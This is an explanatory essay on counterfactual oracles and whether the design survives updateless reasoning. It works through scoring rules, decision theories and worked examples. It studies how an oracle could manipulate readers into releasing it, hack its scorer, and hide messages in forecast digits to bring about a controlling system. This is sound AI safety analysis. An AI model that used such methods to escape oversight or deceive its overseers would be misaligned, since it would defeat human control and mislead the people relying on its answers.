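# Counterfactual oracles scored only when their answers go unread: does the design survive updateless reasoning?

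## What is a counterfactual oracle, and what does it mean to reason updatelessly?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Oracles are attractive because a very capable AI that can only answer has far fewer ways to do harm than one that trades, writes software or runs machinery. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong argued that oracles are safer than AIs that act freely, though not particularly safe. An oracle could still use its answers to manipulate the people who read and act on them.

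A counterfactual oracle is meant to remove that danger by earning reward for accuracy only when nobody sees its answer. Whether this works depends on what the oracle counts as depending on its choice.

### Why an accurate oracle may manipulate

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* shows what can go wrong when an oracle is rewarded for accurate predictions, using the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. Suppose, with invented figures, that its builders ask for the price of a share a week from now, and that the price would end the week at about 103, give or take 5, if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle publishes 115, investors buy until the price reaches 115. If it publishes 90, they sell until the price reaches 90. Either forecast comes out right. A forecast of zero could score even better, because lenders who read it might withdraw their credit and cause the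 company to fail. The price would then be exactly zero, with no random movement to make the forecast less accurate.

A self-fulfilling answer is a prediction that comes true because people read it. It is one kind of manipulative answer, which means any answer chosen for what it makes its readers do. Manipulation in this sense requires no malice, only a scoring rule that favours one answer over another because of how readers react. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also warns of manipulation that doesn't end in a self-fulfilling prediction, where attempts to make the world more predictable never settle on a stable answer. With a long written answer, the worst case is a text that persuades its readers to hand over control of the reward.

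It is hard to object to an oracle's influence as such, since people consult oracles in order to act on what they learn. Heitzig (2026) accepts this in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* and locates the difficulty in the fact that many different reports may each remain true after being announced. Requiring a report to be consistent with its own publication therefore doesn't single one out. In the share example, both 90 and 115 meet this requirement. An accuracy score doesn't settle which one the oracle reports, even though the choice has financial consequences.

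### The counterfactual design

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke first posted the design in 2017. An early draft, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, calls it the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and describes it alongside two other ways of getting safe and useful answers from an oracle.

The oracle answers a question, and then a random draw that it can neither predict nor affect determines whether people read the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle receives no reward. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event, in which a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits until it can measure the quantity in question, and computes a score automatically. Since the oracle has to answer before the draw, and only hidden answers are scored, its best course is to give its honest best estimate of what the quantity will be if nobody reads the answer. For the share, that is 103. The investors still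 see a forecast most of the time, and the oracle produced it as though nobody would read it.

The oracle's honest answer therefore describes a world slightly different from the one in which people read it. For some questions this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks that its users hope to prevent. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer would have a reason to leave out any risk that a warning could avert.

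The design also relies on the reward being episodic. An episode is one question, one answer and the reward for it, and the oracle is meant to care only about that reward. In a comment on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work, a reader asked why an oracle should not answer every question manipulatively until somebody eventually read one of the answers and gave it maximal reward. Armstrong replied that if people are going to read an answer, the episode ends before they do, and that the builders choose the oracle's reward function, so they can, in theory, make it care about only one episode. The rest of the argument assumes that they can do this.

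### Four ways to choose, and one example

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. The main theories agree on everyday cases but disagree when an agent's choice is connected with something it does not cause. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In the version from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her copy sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each cares only about her own money and knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

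Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed **causal decision theory** in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Under this theory, the agent chooses the action with the best effects. Her action has no effect on the other room, so she treats the probability that her copy cooperates as a fixed number, p. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. She therefore defects. Her copy reasons the same way and defects too, so each leaves with $1,000.

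**Evidential decision theory**, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, recommends the action that would be the best news. If she learns that she has cooperated, she also learns that her copy has, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Learning that she has defected is worth only $1,000, so she cooperates. If the copy makes the same choice only with probability q, cooperation is still the better choice with these payoffs as long as q exceeds 50.05%.

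**Functional decision theory**, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. The agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that the same function is running in the other room. Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. They call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from correlation, which they illustrate with an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows simple evidential decision theory avoids smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion is not computing her decision.

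*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's reply to the theory, maintains that a rational choice can leave an agent poorer than an irrational one when the set-up favours people disposed to choose irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to work out subjunctive dependences from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For an oracle, though, which theory is rational matters less than which one describes how the oracle actually chooses.

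**Updateless decision theory** concerns a separate matter, what the agent does with her observations. Wei Dai set out the idea on the forum LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post which, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, did not yet use the name. The procedure has two steps, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states exactly. Before looking at any input, the algorithm considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes the expected utility of implementing it:

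EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories of the world E. M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The algorithm picks the mapping f* with the highest total before it reads its input X, then returns f*(X). Such a mapping is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might be in. Updateless reasoning means choosing the policy that looks best from the prior, the agent's beliefs before any observation, without first updating on what it has observed.

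Updateless reasoning makes a difference in the copy example only if the copies observe something. Suppose they each draw a card, one marked "payer" and the other "receiver". The payer may give up $1,000, and if she does, the receiver gets $1,000,000. The receiver has nothing to decide. If an agent who draws the payer's card updates on it, paying costs her $1,000 and brings her nothing, so she should refuse by both causal and evidential reasoning. If she instead evaluates the policy "pay whenever I draw the payer's card" from before the draw, and recognises that her copy runs the same policy, she finds an even chance of losing $1,000 and an even chance of gaining $1,000,000. The policy is worth $499,500 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though she knows that she is the one who loses money. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from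 2009, is a similar but starker case, in which the situation that benefits never occurs.

Which kinds of dependence an agent counts is a separate choice from whether she conditions on what she has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories by these two choices and derives what each theory does in the plain dilemma. What each theory does in the card draw follows from the same definitions.

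| Theory | Plain dilemma with a copy | After drawing the payer's card |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | defect | refuse |
| Evidential | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless causal | defect | refuse |
| Updateless evidential | cooperate | pay |
| Functional | cooperate | pay |

As the third row shows, choosing a policy in advance does not by itself produce cooperation. An agent who chooses a policy but counts only its physical effects still treats her copy's policy as a given, so paying loses her $500 on average and gains her nothing. The functional theory is already updateless, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not have the agent condition on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for it for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. The two theories lead to the same choices in both versions of the copy example, so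 for an oracle the important distinction is between agents who take both extra considerations into account and agents who leave one out.

### Influence without causation

An agent has acausal influence over something when that thing depends on her choice in some way other than through the choice's effects. The clearest example is the copy's move in the other room. Acausal influence does not involve signals that travel backwards in time.

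Suppose the agent is about to cooperate when a technician grabs her hand and uses it to press "defect". Her copy, undisturbed, still cooperates. If pressing the button caused the copy's move, either forwards or backwards in time, the technician's interference would have changed that move too. The copy's move instead depends on the computation that both of them run, which the technician did not change.

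The same holds when the copy has already chosen. In the comments under *Oracle paper*, a reader imagined an oracle whose output, if many oracles gave it, would lead to one of them going free and freeing the rest. An oracle that gives this output gains evidence that earlier oracles, which reason similarly, gave it too, so it has reason to think its own release is more likely. Its choice changes its best guess about what has already happened, though the reader noted that this is "not causally changing the past". This is the evidential version of the idea. On the functional account, the correlation would count only if the earlier oracles were running the same decision procedure, or something that accurately represents it.

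### Whose reasoning is updateless?

Discussions of oracles often conflate two situations that need different remedies. In the first, the oracle itself reasons updatelessly. In the second, another agent reasons updatelessly about the oracle, which may itself be an ordinary causal reasoner.

The copy example shows the second situation if the copy is replaced with a stranger who promises to send the agent $2,000 afterwards if she cooperates. A causal agent gains by cooperating if the stranger keeps the promise, since she gives up $1,000 and gets $2,000. Only the stranger's reasoning is unusual. Once the agent has cooperated, a purely causal stranger who cares only about money and expects no further dealings keeps the $2,000. A stranger who follows the policy that looked best in advance pays, because a known readiness to pay is what made the agent cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case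 with this structure, in which a driver who needs no special decision theory rescues a traveller from the desert only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay after reaching the city.

Builders who managed to make their own oracle a strictly causal reasoner would therefore have dealt with only the first situation. The second depends on agents that other people build, perhaps later and with less care. Armstrong himself argued in a later post, *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles*, that this kind of reasoning defeats the counterfactual design. He added that whether an oracle would attempt anything harmful depends on its decision theory, its incentives and the details of the set-up.

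### The question

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the formal case for the design in causal terms. In its diagram of the counterfactual oracle, the actual world, where people read the answer, has no influence on the reward. The paper concludes that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier work on incentives assumed agents that follow causal decision theory, and that agents that follow other theories will face different incentives.

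The oracle gets no reward in an episode where people read its answer. Manipulation can therefore benefit it only if the policy of giving manipulative answers raises its reward in another episode, where the answer stays hidden and no reader has reacted to it. Similarly, the payer in the card draw gains nothing by paying in her own position, and her policy benefits her only through its effect in the other position. An oracle that chooses a whole policy takes any such connection into account, while one that counts only the effects of its present answer ignores it. Does hiding the scored answers still remove the incentive to manipulate if the oracle counts everything that depends on its policy?

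## Why does scoring only unread answers discourage manipulation?

A short calculation supports the counterfactual design for an oracle that counts only the effects of its present answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) carry it out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for a deliberately dangerous oracle. The mathematics is sound but depends on several premises about the machinery around the oracle.

### An oracle that can talk its way out

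In the model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and can affect the outside world only through its answer. When someone asks it a question, it picks one output from a list o₁, o₂, … oₙ, e. Most outputs end the episode. The output e is a message that eventually leads its readers to release the oracle, which gives it the highest reward available.

Nobody knows how persuasive such a message could be, or whether one exists for a given reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one does, reasoning that a design safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones.

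An intelligent oracle in this position chooses e. Suppose, with invented figures, that the honest answer earns 0.9 and release earns 1. The oracle would prefer e even if it didn't dislike being confined, because e earns more. This would still be true if the honest answer earned 0.99.

The builders could switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It would then gain nothing from being released, because the episode would be over. But it would also gain nothing from answering accurately, so it would have no reason to prefer a forecast to a string of random digits. The counterfactual design keeps the early switch-off and adds a rare case in which it rewards accuracy.

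### The reward and the scoring rule

Let F be the quantity in question, such as a share price three months from now, and let o be the oracle's answer. E is the erasure event, which has probability ε. The indicator I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a score for accuracy. An answer that people read therefore earns zero. After an erasure, the automatic scorer takes the value of F from a source that the builders chose in advance.

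S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of making nothing and a 30% chance of making 100, so its expected profit is 30. If the penalty is the size of the error, the expected penalty is 30 for a forecast of 0 and 42 for a forecast of 30, so the forecaster should say 0. If the penalty is the square of the error, the expected penalties are 3,000 and 2,100, so 30 is the better forecast.

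There is a general recipe for proper scoring rules. Take any differentiable function g that is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards everywhere, and set

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

The score, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), is the height at F of the line tangent to the graph of g at o. Because the score is linear in F, its expected value is g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o), where μ is the expected value of F. This is the height of the same line at μ. The graph of g bends upward, so the tangent lies below it everywhere except at o. The expected score therefore can't exceed g(μ), and it reaches g(μ) only if o = μ.

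For g(o) = o² the slope g′(o) is 2o, and the formula becomes

S_g(F, o) = o² + 2o(F − o) = 2Fo − o² = F² − (F − o)²

This is the usual penalty for squared error with F² added. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the oracle can't influence F², so the extra term doesn't change which answer is best. That is true when the answer is erased, but if people read the answer and F depends on it, the extra term rewards the oracle for making F large.

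The same reward can cover several questions at once by adding their scores within one erasure event. It can also cover questions with a list of possible outcomes. The oracle names an outcome and a probability p for it, and the builders choose a function g that increases with p. If the oracle reports the probability honestly, its expected score is g(p), so it does best by naming the most likely outcome. With g(p) = p², naming an outcome with a 60% chance gives an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

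### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

The derivation has four steps.

1. The expected reward for the answer o is ε times its expected score in an erasure, plus (1 − ε) times zero.
2. Since ε is a fixed positive number, it doesn't affect which answer is best. With the rule S_g, the oracle should choose the o that maximises g(o) + (E(F | E, o) − o)g′(o), where E(F | E, o) is the expected value of F given an erasure and the answer o.
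3. In an erasure nobody reads the answer, so F does not depend on it: E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.
4. The expected value of F is now a constant, and the argument about the touching line applies. The best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

The safety claim depends on step 3. The oracle no longer has an incentive to output e, because release brings no reward and an automatic scorer treats e as just another forecast, presumably a bad one.

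The scoring rule alone would not discourage manipulation. A proper scoring rule elicits an honest forecast when the forecast doesn't affect the quantity being predicted. As *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out, there is no single fixed truth to score an oracle's predictions against if those predictions influence the world. Without step 3, an oracle that settles on a fixed point o (a self-fulfilling prediction) has an expected score of g(o), so it gains by steering the world towards values where g is high.

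Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) states a stronger version of step 3. He describes an oracle with no reward function that receives a series of observations and predicts the next one on the assumption that its prediction will be erased. His condition is that, given the history and an erasure, the probability of each possible next observation does not depend on what the oracle predicts. He adds that this holds only if the set-up is well designed and leaks no information.

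The stronger version matters for some scores. With S_g, the answer only has to leave the average of F unchanged, because the expected score depends on F only through its average. With the plain squared-error penalty, an oracle could also gain by making F less variable, as in the earlier example where a forecast drove a share's price to exactly zero. So under that penalty the answer must also leave the spread of F unchanged.

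Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) reach Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion by a different method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They draw the situation as a diagram whose arrows point from causes to effects. They define an agent as having an incentive to control a variable if controlling it would raise the highest expected reward the agent could get. This requires a chain of arrows from the variable to the reward.

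An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world, and the state of the world affects the oracle's reward. The counterfactual design always breaks one of these links. When people read the answer, the reward doesn't depend on the state of the world, and when the answer is erased unread, it can't affect the world. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the oracle is unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

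Their wording makes it clear that the oracle still has an incentive in erased episodes to make the world match its answer, since a match would raise its score. It fails to do so only because the design prevents anyone from reading the answer.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network to predict each one's profit. If nobody reads the prediction, company i makes 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of whatever the network predicted. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 units and learned only from erased episodes.

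For the company whose unread profit is 6, the fully trained network predicts 6. If people read that prediction, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. A self-fulfilling prediction o would satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5.

The table compares three possible answers for this company. Its scores use S_g with g(o) = o² and follow from the profit rule. They are not results of the experiment, in which Armstrong and O'Rourke trained only the counterfactual version.

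| Answer | Profit if people read it | Score in an erasure | Squared error if read | Score if read answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 36 | 3.24 | 57.6 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 15.75 | 0 | 110.25 |
| 100 | 64.2 | −8,800 | 1,281.64 | 2,840 |

In an erasure, the best answer is 6. If read answers were scored by squared error, the best answer would be 10.5. If they were scored by S_g, there would be no best answer, because the score would be 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as the prediction o rises. The oracle could then score well by predicting an absurdly high profit, even though the forecast would be far off. A rule that rewards honest forecasts of a fixed quantity can therefore reward extreme exaggeration when the quantity depends on the forecast.

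In the simulation, the network's error fell to zero on erased episodes but stayed above zero on episodes where the public saw the prediction. If the network has learned exactly how much profit each company makes when nobody reads the prediction, its predictions will be too low by 30% of that profit when people do read them. Over 26 companies asked about equally often, this gives a mean squared error of about 19.

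Training on the read episodes would have removed that error but led to self-fulfilling predictions, even without any strategy for manipulating readers. If a learner kept replacing its forecast for this company with the profit it had just observed, the forecast would go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually approach 10.5.

The experiment shows which quantity the network learns to predict. It doesn't test whether a capable oracle would manipulate anyone, because the network had no output like e, and Armstrong and O'Rourke built the independence of the erased profits into the simulation. Support for the safety claim has to come from the derivation and its premises.

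### What the derivation takes for granted

Armstrong and O'Rourke state most of the following premises but only imply that the draw is unpredictable. The consequences of each premise failing follow from the reward formula.

1. **The oracle cannot manipulate the scorer.** The derivation treats the score as a true measure of accuracy. If some output made the scoring system register a perfect result whatever F turned out to be, that output would beat the honest answer. It would also do its work in exactly those episodes in which no human is looking.

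2. **The oracle's concern with reward stops at the end of the episode.** Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 1%. The honest answer then has an expected reward of at most 0.01. If the oracle also cared about reward after its release, and release were worth 1, the output e would be worth 0.99, because people read 99% of the answers. The rarity of erasures, which makes the oracle useful, also makes this premise very costly to get wrong.

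3. **The oracle can neither predict nor influence the draw.** If it knew that people were about to read its answer, every output would earn zero, e included, and it would have no reason to be honest. An oracle that could influence the draw would have a different problem to exploit. Under a squared-error penalty an erased answer earns at most zero, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

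4. **Nothing that determines F in an erasure depends on the answer.** It isn't enough that people don't read it. If the oracle took longer over some answers than others, and its operators traded shares on the delay, the answer would affect the price without anyone having seen it. Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure can also break this premise, and for an oracle that counts dependence through its policy, even perfect physical isolation may not establish it.

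The independence premise also limits what people can usefully ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and lets the scoring system record the result. The builders therefore have to make some expensive measurements without seeing the forecast. With ε at 1%, ten thousand questions give the oracle only about a hundred scored answers to learn from.

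### Can the scorer be secure?

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) at first argued that a simple enough scorer would satisfy the premise about manipulation. The builders would keep the oracle's answer in a protected system until scoring, so that it couldn't affect the measured value. People could see the question but not the answer. The scorer would compute a simple distance between the answer and the measured value. Dai wrote that under those conditions the oracle could not hack its reward or make self-confirming predictions.

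Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical system and the oracle's output can affect it. The scorer does not measure how correct the answer is by the standard the builders had in mind. He thought that if the proposal is to make the scorer very hard to hack, it has the same problem as any attempt to keep a dangerous AI in a box, because the builders are still running a system that searches for ways to hurt them.

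Dai replied by asking how large the danger was. He suggested that the risk would be much smaller if the answer sat in a memory buffer with minimal processing, and the scorer only compared it with an independently measured value, than if people read the answer before scoring it. Paul Christiano, who had proposed a closely related design, thought the danger depended on what kind of system training would produce, because ordinary training does not itself push a system towards hacking its scorer.

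Dai then tried to say which kind of oracle the builders should want. One kind might minimise the true distance between its answer and the measured value. Another might minimise the number the scoring machine outputs, and only this kind would hack the machine. Dai thought for a while that the first kind would fully meet Turner's concern, although both would behave the same way in training as long as no hacking took place.

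He withdrew this in a further comment. An oracle that minimises the true distance can change the measured value as well as its answer. A share forecaster that escaped its box could move the price to match its forecast and get a perfect score. Dai concluded that the builders need an oracle that minimises its error while pretending to have no causal influence on the measured value. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

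Turner's objection refutes the claim that hacking can't happen. The derivation is still valid, but it compares answers only when its premises hold, so it gives an oracle that finds a way to violate them no reason not to.

How much this matters in practice probably depends on the form of the answer. An oracle has very little room to manipulate the scoring with a two-decimal number that a machine subtracts from another number, but much more with a long text that a second AI has to grade. In both cases, the design removes human readers from the scoring, and they are likely the easiest part of the system to manipulate. Dai makes the same point when he compares the design with ordinary reward-based training, and his later concession doesn't undo it.

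### An honest answer can still do harm

The design removes a reason to choose e, but the oracle could still output e. The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cannot output e because it must choose from a short list of answers that its builders believe to be safe. But it is rewarded for answers that people read, so it can still gain reward by making a self-fulfilling prediction. A counterfactual oracle is not restricted to a list or limited in length, and if its honest answer happens to be dangerous, nothing in the reward stops that answer from reaching its readers.

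Dai describes one way this could happen. An oracle that has to predict human behaviour but can only approximate it might end up predicting a human-like agent with non-human values, and people would then be taking advice from that agent. This is one of several reasons he gives for calling Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading.

Even a correct estimate can do damage. Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. In his example, the chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would report about 40%. Under his formula for how people react, reading that figure lowers the chance to about 31%, a drop of nine percentage points. Reporting 31% instead would lower it to about 23%, and further corrections of this sort would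 bring it down to 10%, where the forecast would match the actual chance. The counterfactual oracle avoids this further decline because it does not adjust its estimate for readers' reactions.

Heitzig complains that such an answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone who has read it knows that its assumption of going unread is false. Armstrong considers this a merit, because it gives the answer a plain meaning, with no loop between the forecast and the outcome. He also suggests running the predictor again without assuming an erasure, and using the gap between the two forecasts to estimate how far the prediction could shift the outcome. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the forecasts would be 6 and 10.5. The second is self-fulfilling, so whoever compared them would have to keep it from the market.

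If their reaction to the answer would change the outcome, readers have to allow for it. Someone who reads "6" and knows the 70% and 60% figures can work out that the profit will be 7.8, but investors in a real company have no such formula.

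## Does updateless reasoning change the answer of a single oracle?

For one oracle that answers one question, updateless reasoning makes no difference. If a policy π fixes the oracle's answer, then before the draw it is worth

V(π) = ε · E(S | E, π)

where E(S | E, π) is the expected accuracy score in an erasure if the oracle follows π. As in the derivation for a causal oracle, the constant ε doesn't affect which answer is best, so an oracle that chooses from the prior gives the same answer as one that takes the erasure for granted. With ε at 1%, answers that would score 0.8 and 0.7 in an erasure are worth 0.008 and 0.007 in advance, which leaves their order unchanged.

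The result extends to an oracle that settles in advance how it will answer every question it might face. Let x stand for the question together with anything else the oracle knows when it answers, and let P(x) be its probability. Then

V(π) = ε · Σ P(x) · E(S | E, x, π)

Suppose the score for x depends on the policy only through π(x), the answer the policy gives to x. The oracle can then maximise each term of the sum separately. The best policy gives the best answer to each question, so choosing the policy from the prior gains the oracle nothing. Updateless reasoning can change the oracle's answers only if the score for one question depends on what the policy does in other situations.

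### Counterfactual mugging

The thought experiment in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) relies on that kind of dependence. Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega will never make the offer again.

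If the agent updates on the coin, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing and updateless decision theory recommends paying, the same split as over the payer's card.

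The oracle also faces a random draw with two branches, but its reward in each branch doesn't depend on what it would do in the other. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever the answer was. If the answer is erased, the reward depends on the answer and on the quantity F. This would become a counterfactual mugging only if what the oracle tells people when they read its answers made F easier to predict when the answer is erased.

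Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega also depends on its prior. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is the better policy only when 4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p, which means p must be below about 33%. An updateless oracle would have to weigh manipulation in the same way. Readers who notice a manipulative message might react in ways that make F harder to predict, so manipulation is attractive only if the oracle expects the gains to outweigh such losses.

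### The independence premise for a policy

The safety argument for a causal oracle needs the erased answer to leave F alone, which in its strong form is P(F | E, o) = P(F | E) for every answer o. An oracle that compares policies needs more:

P(F | E, π) = P(F | E) for every policy π

Any leak from the written answer to F would also show up as a difference between policies, so this condition includes the earlier one. It also rules out influence that bypasses the written answer, which builders can't prevent just by locking the answer away.

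MacDermott and colleagues state the difference formally. Let D be the agent's decision and D̃ the rule that produces it. A causal agent ranks decisions by E[U | do(D = d), observations]. The "do" means that she imagines setting D from outside, which cuts the link between the decision and the rule, so she learns nothing from changing D about anything else that depends on the rule. A functional agent ranks rules by E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], without conditioning on her observations. She therefore takes into account everything that depends on the rule, including other people's predictions of what she will do. MacDermott and colleagues argue that one should always treat an accurate prediction as depending on the rule. If it depended on the decision instead, then the prediction and the decision would each depend on the other whenever the agent saw the prediction before deciding.

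In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, an erasure cuts the arrow from the oracle's answer to the state of the world, which is enough for a causal oracle. But if we add the oracle's decision rule to the diagram, with an arrow from the rule to somebody's prediction of the answer and another from that prediction to the world, the erasure leaves both arrows in place.

### People who can guess the hidden answer

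Predictors less exotic than Omega could make a prediction of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic oracle, including its operators, could run it on the same question and get the exact hidden answer. A trader who has followed the oracle's earlier forecasts could make a rougher guess.

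The company with an unread profit of 6, from the simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, can serve as an example. It makes 4.2 + 0.6o if people read the forecast o. Suppose, as an invented extension of their model, that after an erasure people guess the answer correctly and react half as strongly as if they had read it. The profit then lies halfway between the two cases:

F = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (4.2 + 0.6o) = 5.1 + 0.3o

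A causal oracle treats the guess as fixed and reports the profit it expects. If the guess is also correct, the oracle's answer o must satisfy o = 5.1 + 0.3o, so o is about 7.29. That answer is honest, but it no longer describes a company free of the oracle's influence, which would make a profit of 6.

An updateless oracle recognises that the guess will follow its policy. Under squared error it also reports 7.29, which makes its error zero. Under the rule S_g with g(o) = o², its score is

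2o(5.1 + 0.3o) − o² = 10.2o − 0.4o²

This is highest at o = 12.75, when the profit would be only about 8.93. The updateless oracle therefore exaggerates, even though nobody has read the answer. The earlier exaggeration under this scoring rule arose when people read answers that counted for reward. Here only erased answers count, but accurate guesses still lead the oracle to exaggerate, though only if it treats those guesses as depending on its policy.

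Operators could reduce this problem by guarding the weights and refusing to rerun the oracle after an erasure. It is harder to stop the oracle's other answers from affecting F.

### Repeated questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke expect people to use the design repeatedly. They write that as soon as one oracle has finished, its users can run another to ask more questions. They warn only against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

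In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would respect even this restriction. The operators will want the answers that erasures hide, so they are likely to ask again, perhaps in other words. Rubi and Johannes describe this as a special case of a broader problem. The oracle's answers to different questions may be logically connected, so the answers people read can carry information about the ones they don't.

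The most worrying case requires only that an answer to one question can lead its readers to do something that affects the quantity in another, even if the questions are unrelated. The following calculation is an original illustration with invented scores, not a published result.

Suppose people ask an oracle 1,000 questions, with ε at 0.01. They read about 990 of the answers, and about 10 are erased. The oracle could follow an honest policy, or it could add the same hidden message to every forecast, perhaps in the last few digits. The message is meant to get readers to build or release a system that takes control of the quantities people ask about and holds them at predictable values. If this happens before an erased question arrives, the oracle can see the values and forecast them perfectly.

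The scores in an erased episode are as follows.

| When the erased question arrives | Honest answer | Honest answer with hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the quantity | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| A system that the oracle's messages brought about controls the quantity | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The message lowers the oracle's score by 0.001 because the altered digits make the forecast slightly less accurate. The illustration assumes that the message does not lower the score in a controlled world.

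Let q be the probability that the messages in earlier answers have brought the quantity under control by the time an erased question arrives. To keep things simple, assume that this never happens under the honest policy. The two policies are worth

honest: ε × 0.800

manipulative: ε × [(1 − q) × 0.799 + q × 1.000] = ε × (0.799 + 0.201q)

The manipulative policy is better when 0.201q is greater than 0.001, that is, when q is above about 0.5%. If q is 10%, the expected score in an erased episode rises from 0.800 to about 0.819.

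The erasure probability cancels out of the comparison because making erasures rarer reduces the reward from both policies in the same proportion. Rarer erasures therefore don't discourage manipulation, but they do affect q, because people read more manipulative answers before each erased one. At an erasure probability of 1%, people read an average of 99 answers before the first erasure. If 99 answers each had an independent chance of about one in 20,000 of succeeding, q would reach the threshold.

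The assumption that the messages succeed or fail independently is generous. A reader who ignores one message will probably ignore the next, and if building or releasing such a system requires several people's approval, all the messages may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, 99 messages are no more likely to succeed than one, and that one needs a 0.5% chance of success.

The threshold also depends on the scores. It equals the score lost by including the message divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from control, which here is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.200). If a message lowered the score by 0.05, manipulation would need a 20% chance of success. If the honest answer already scored 0.990, control could add only 0.010, and even a message that lowered the score by 0.001 would need about a 9% chance. The incentive to manipulate is therefore greatest for questions that are hard to predict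 and whose answers can hold a hidden message with little loss of score. A forecast rounded to two digits has much less room for such a message than a long report.

The calculation requires control to be in place before the oracle gives the answer that is erased. A system that took control afterwards would have to work out what the oracle had said to make it come true. A later AI that rewards the oracle would also have to work out the erased answer.

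### Why a causal oracle leaves the message out

A causal oracle that chooses each answer separately treats the state of the world as fixed, since its present answer can't change earlier ones. If nobody controls the quantity, including the message lowers its score by 0.001. If some system does control it, the message makes no difference to the score. The oracle therefore leaves the message out, however likely it thinks control is.

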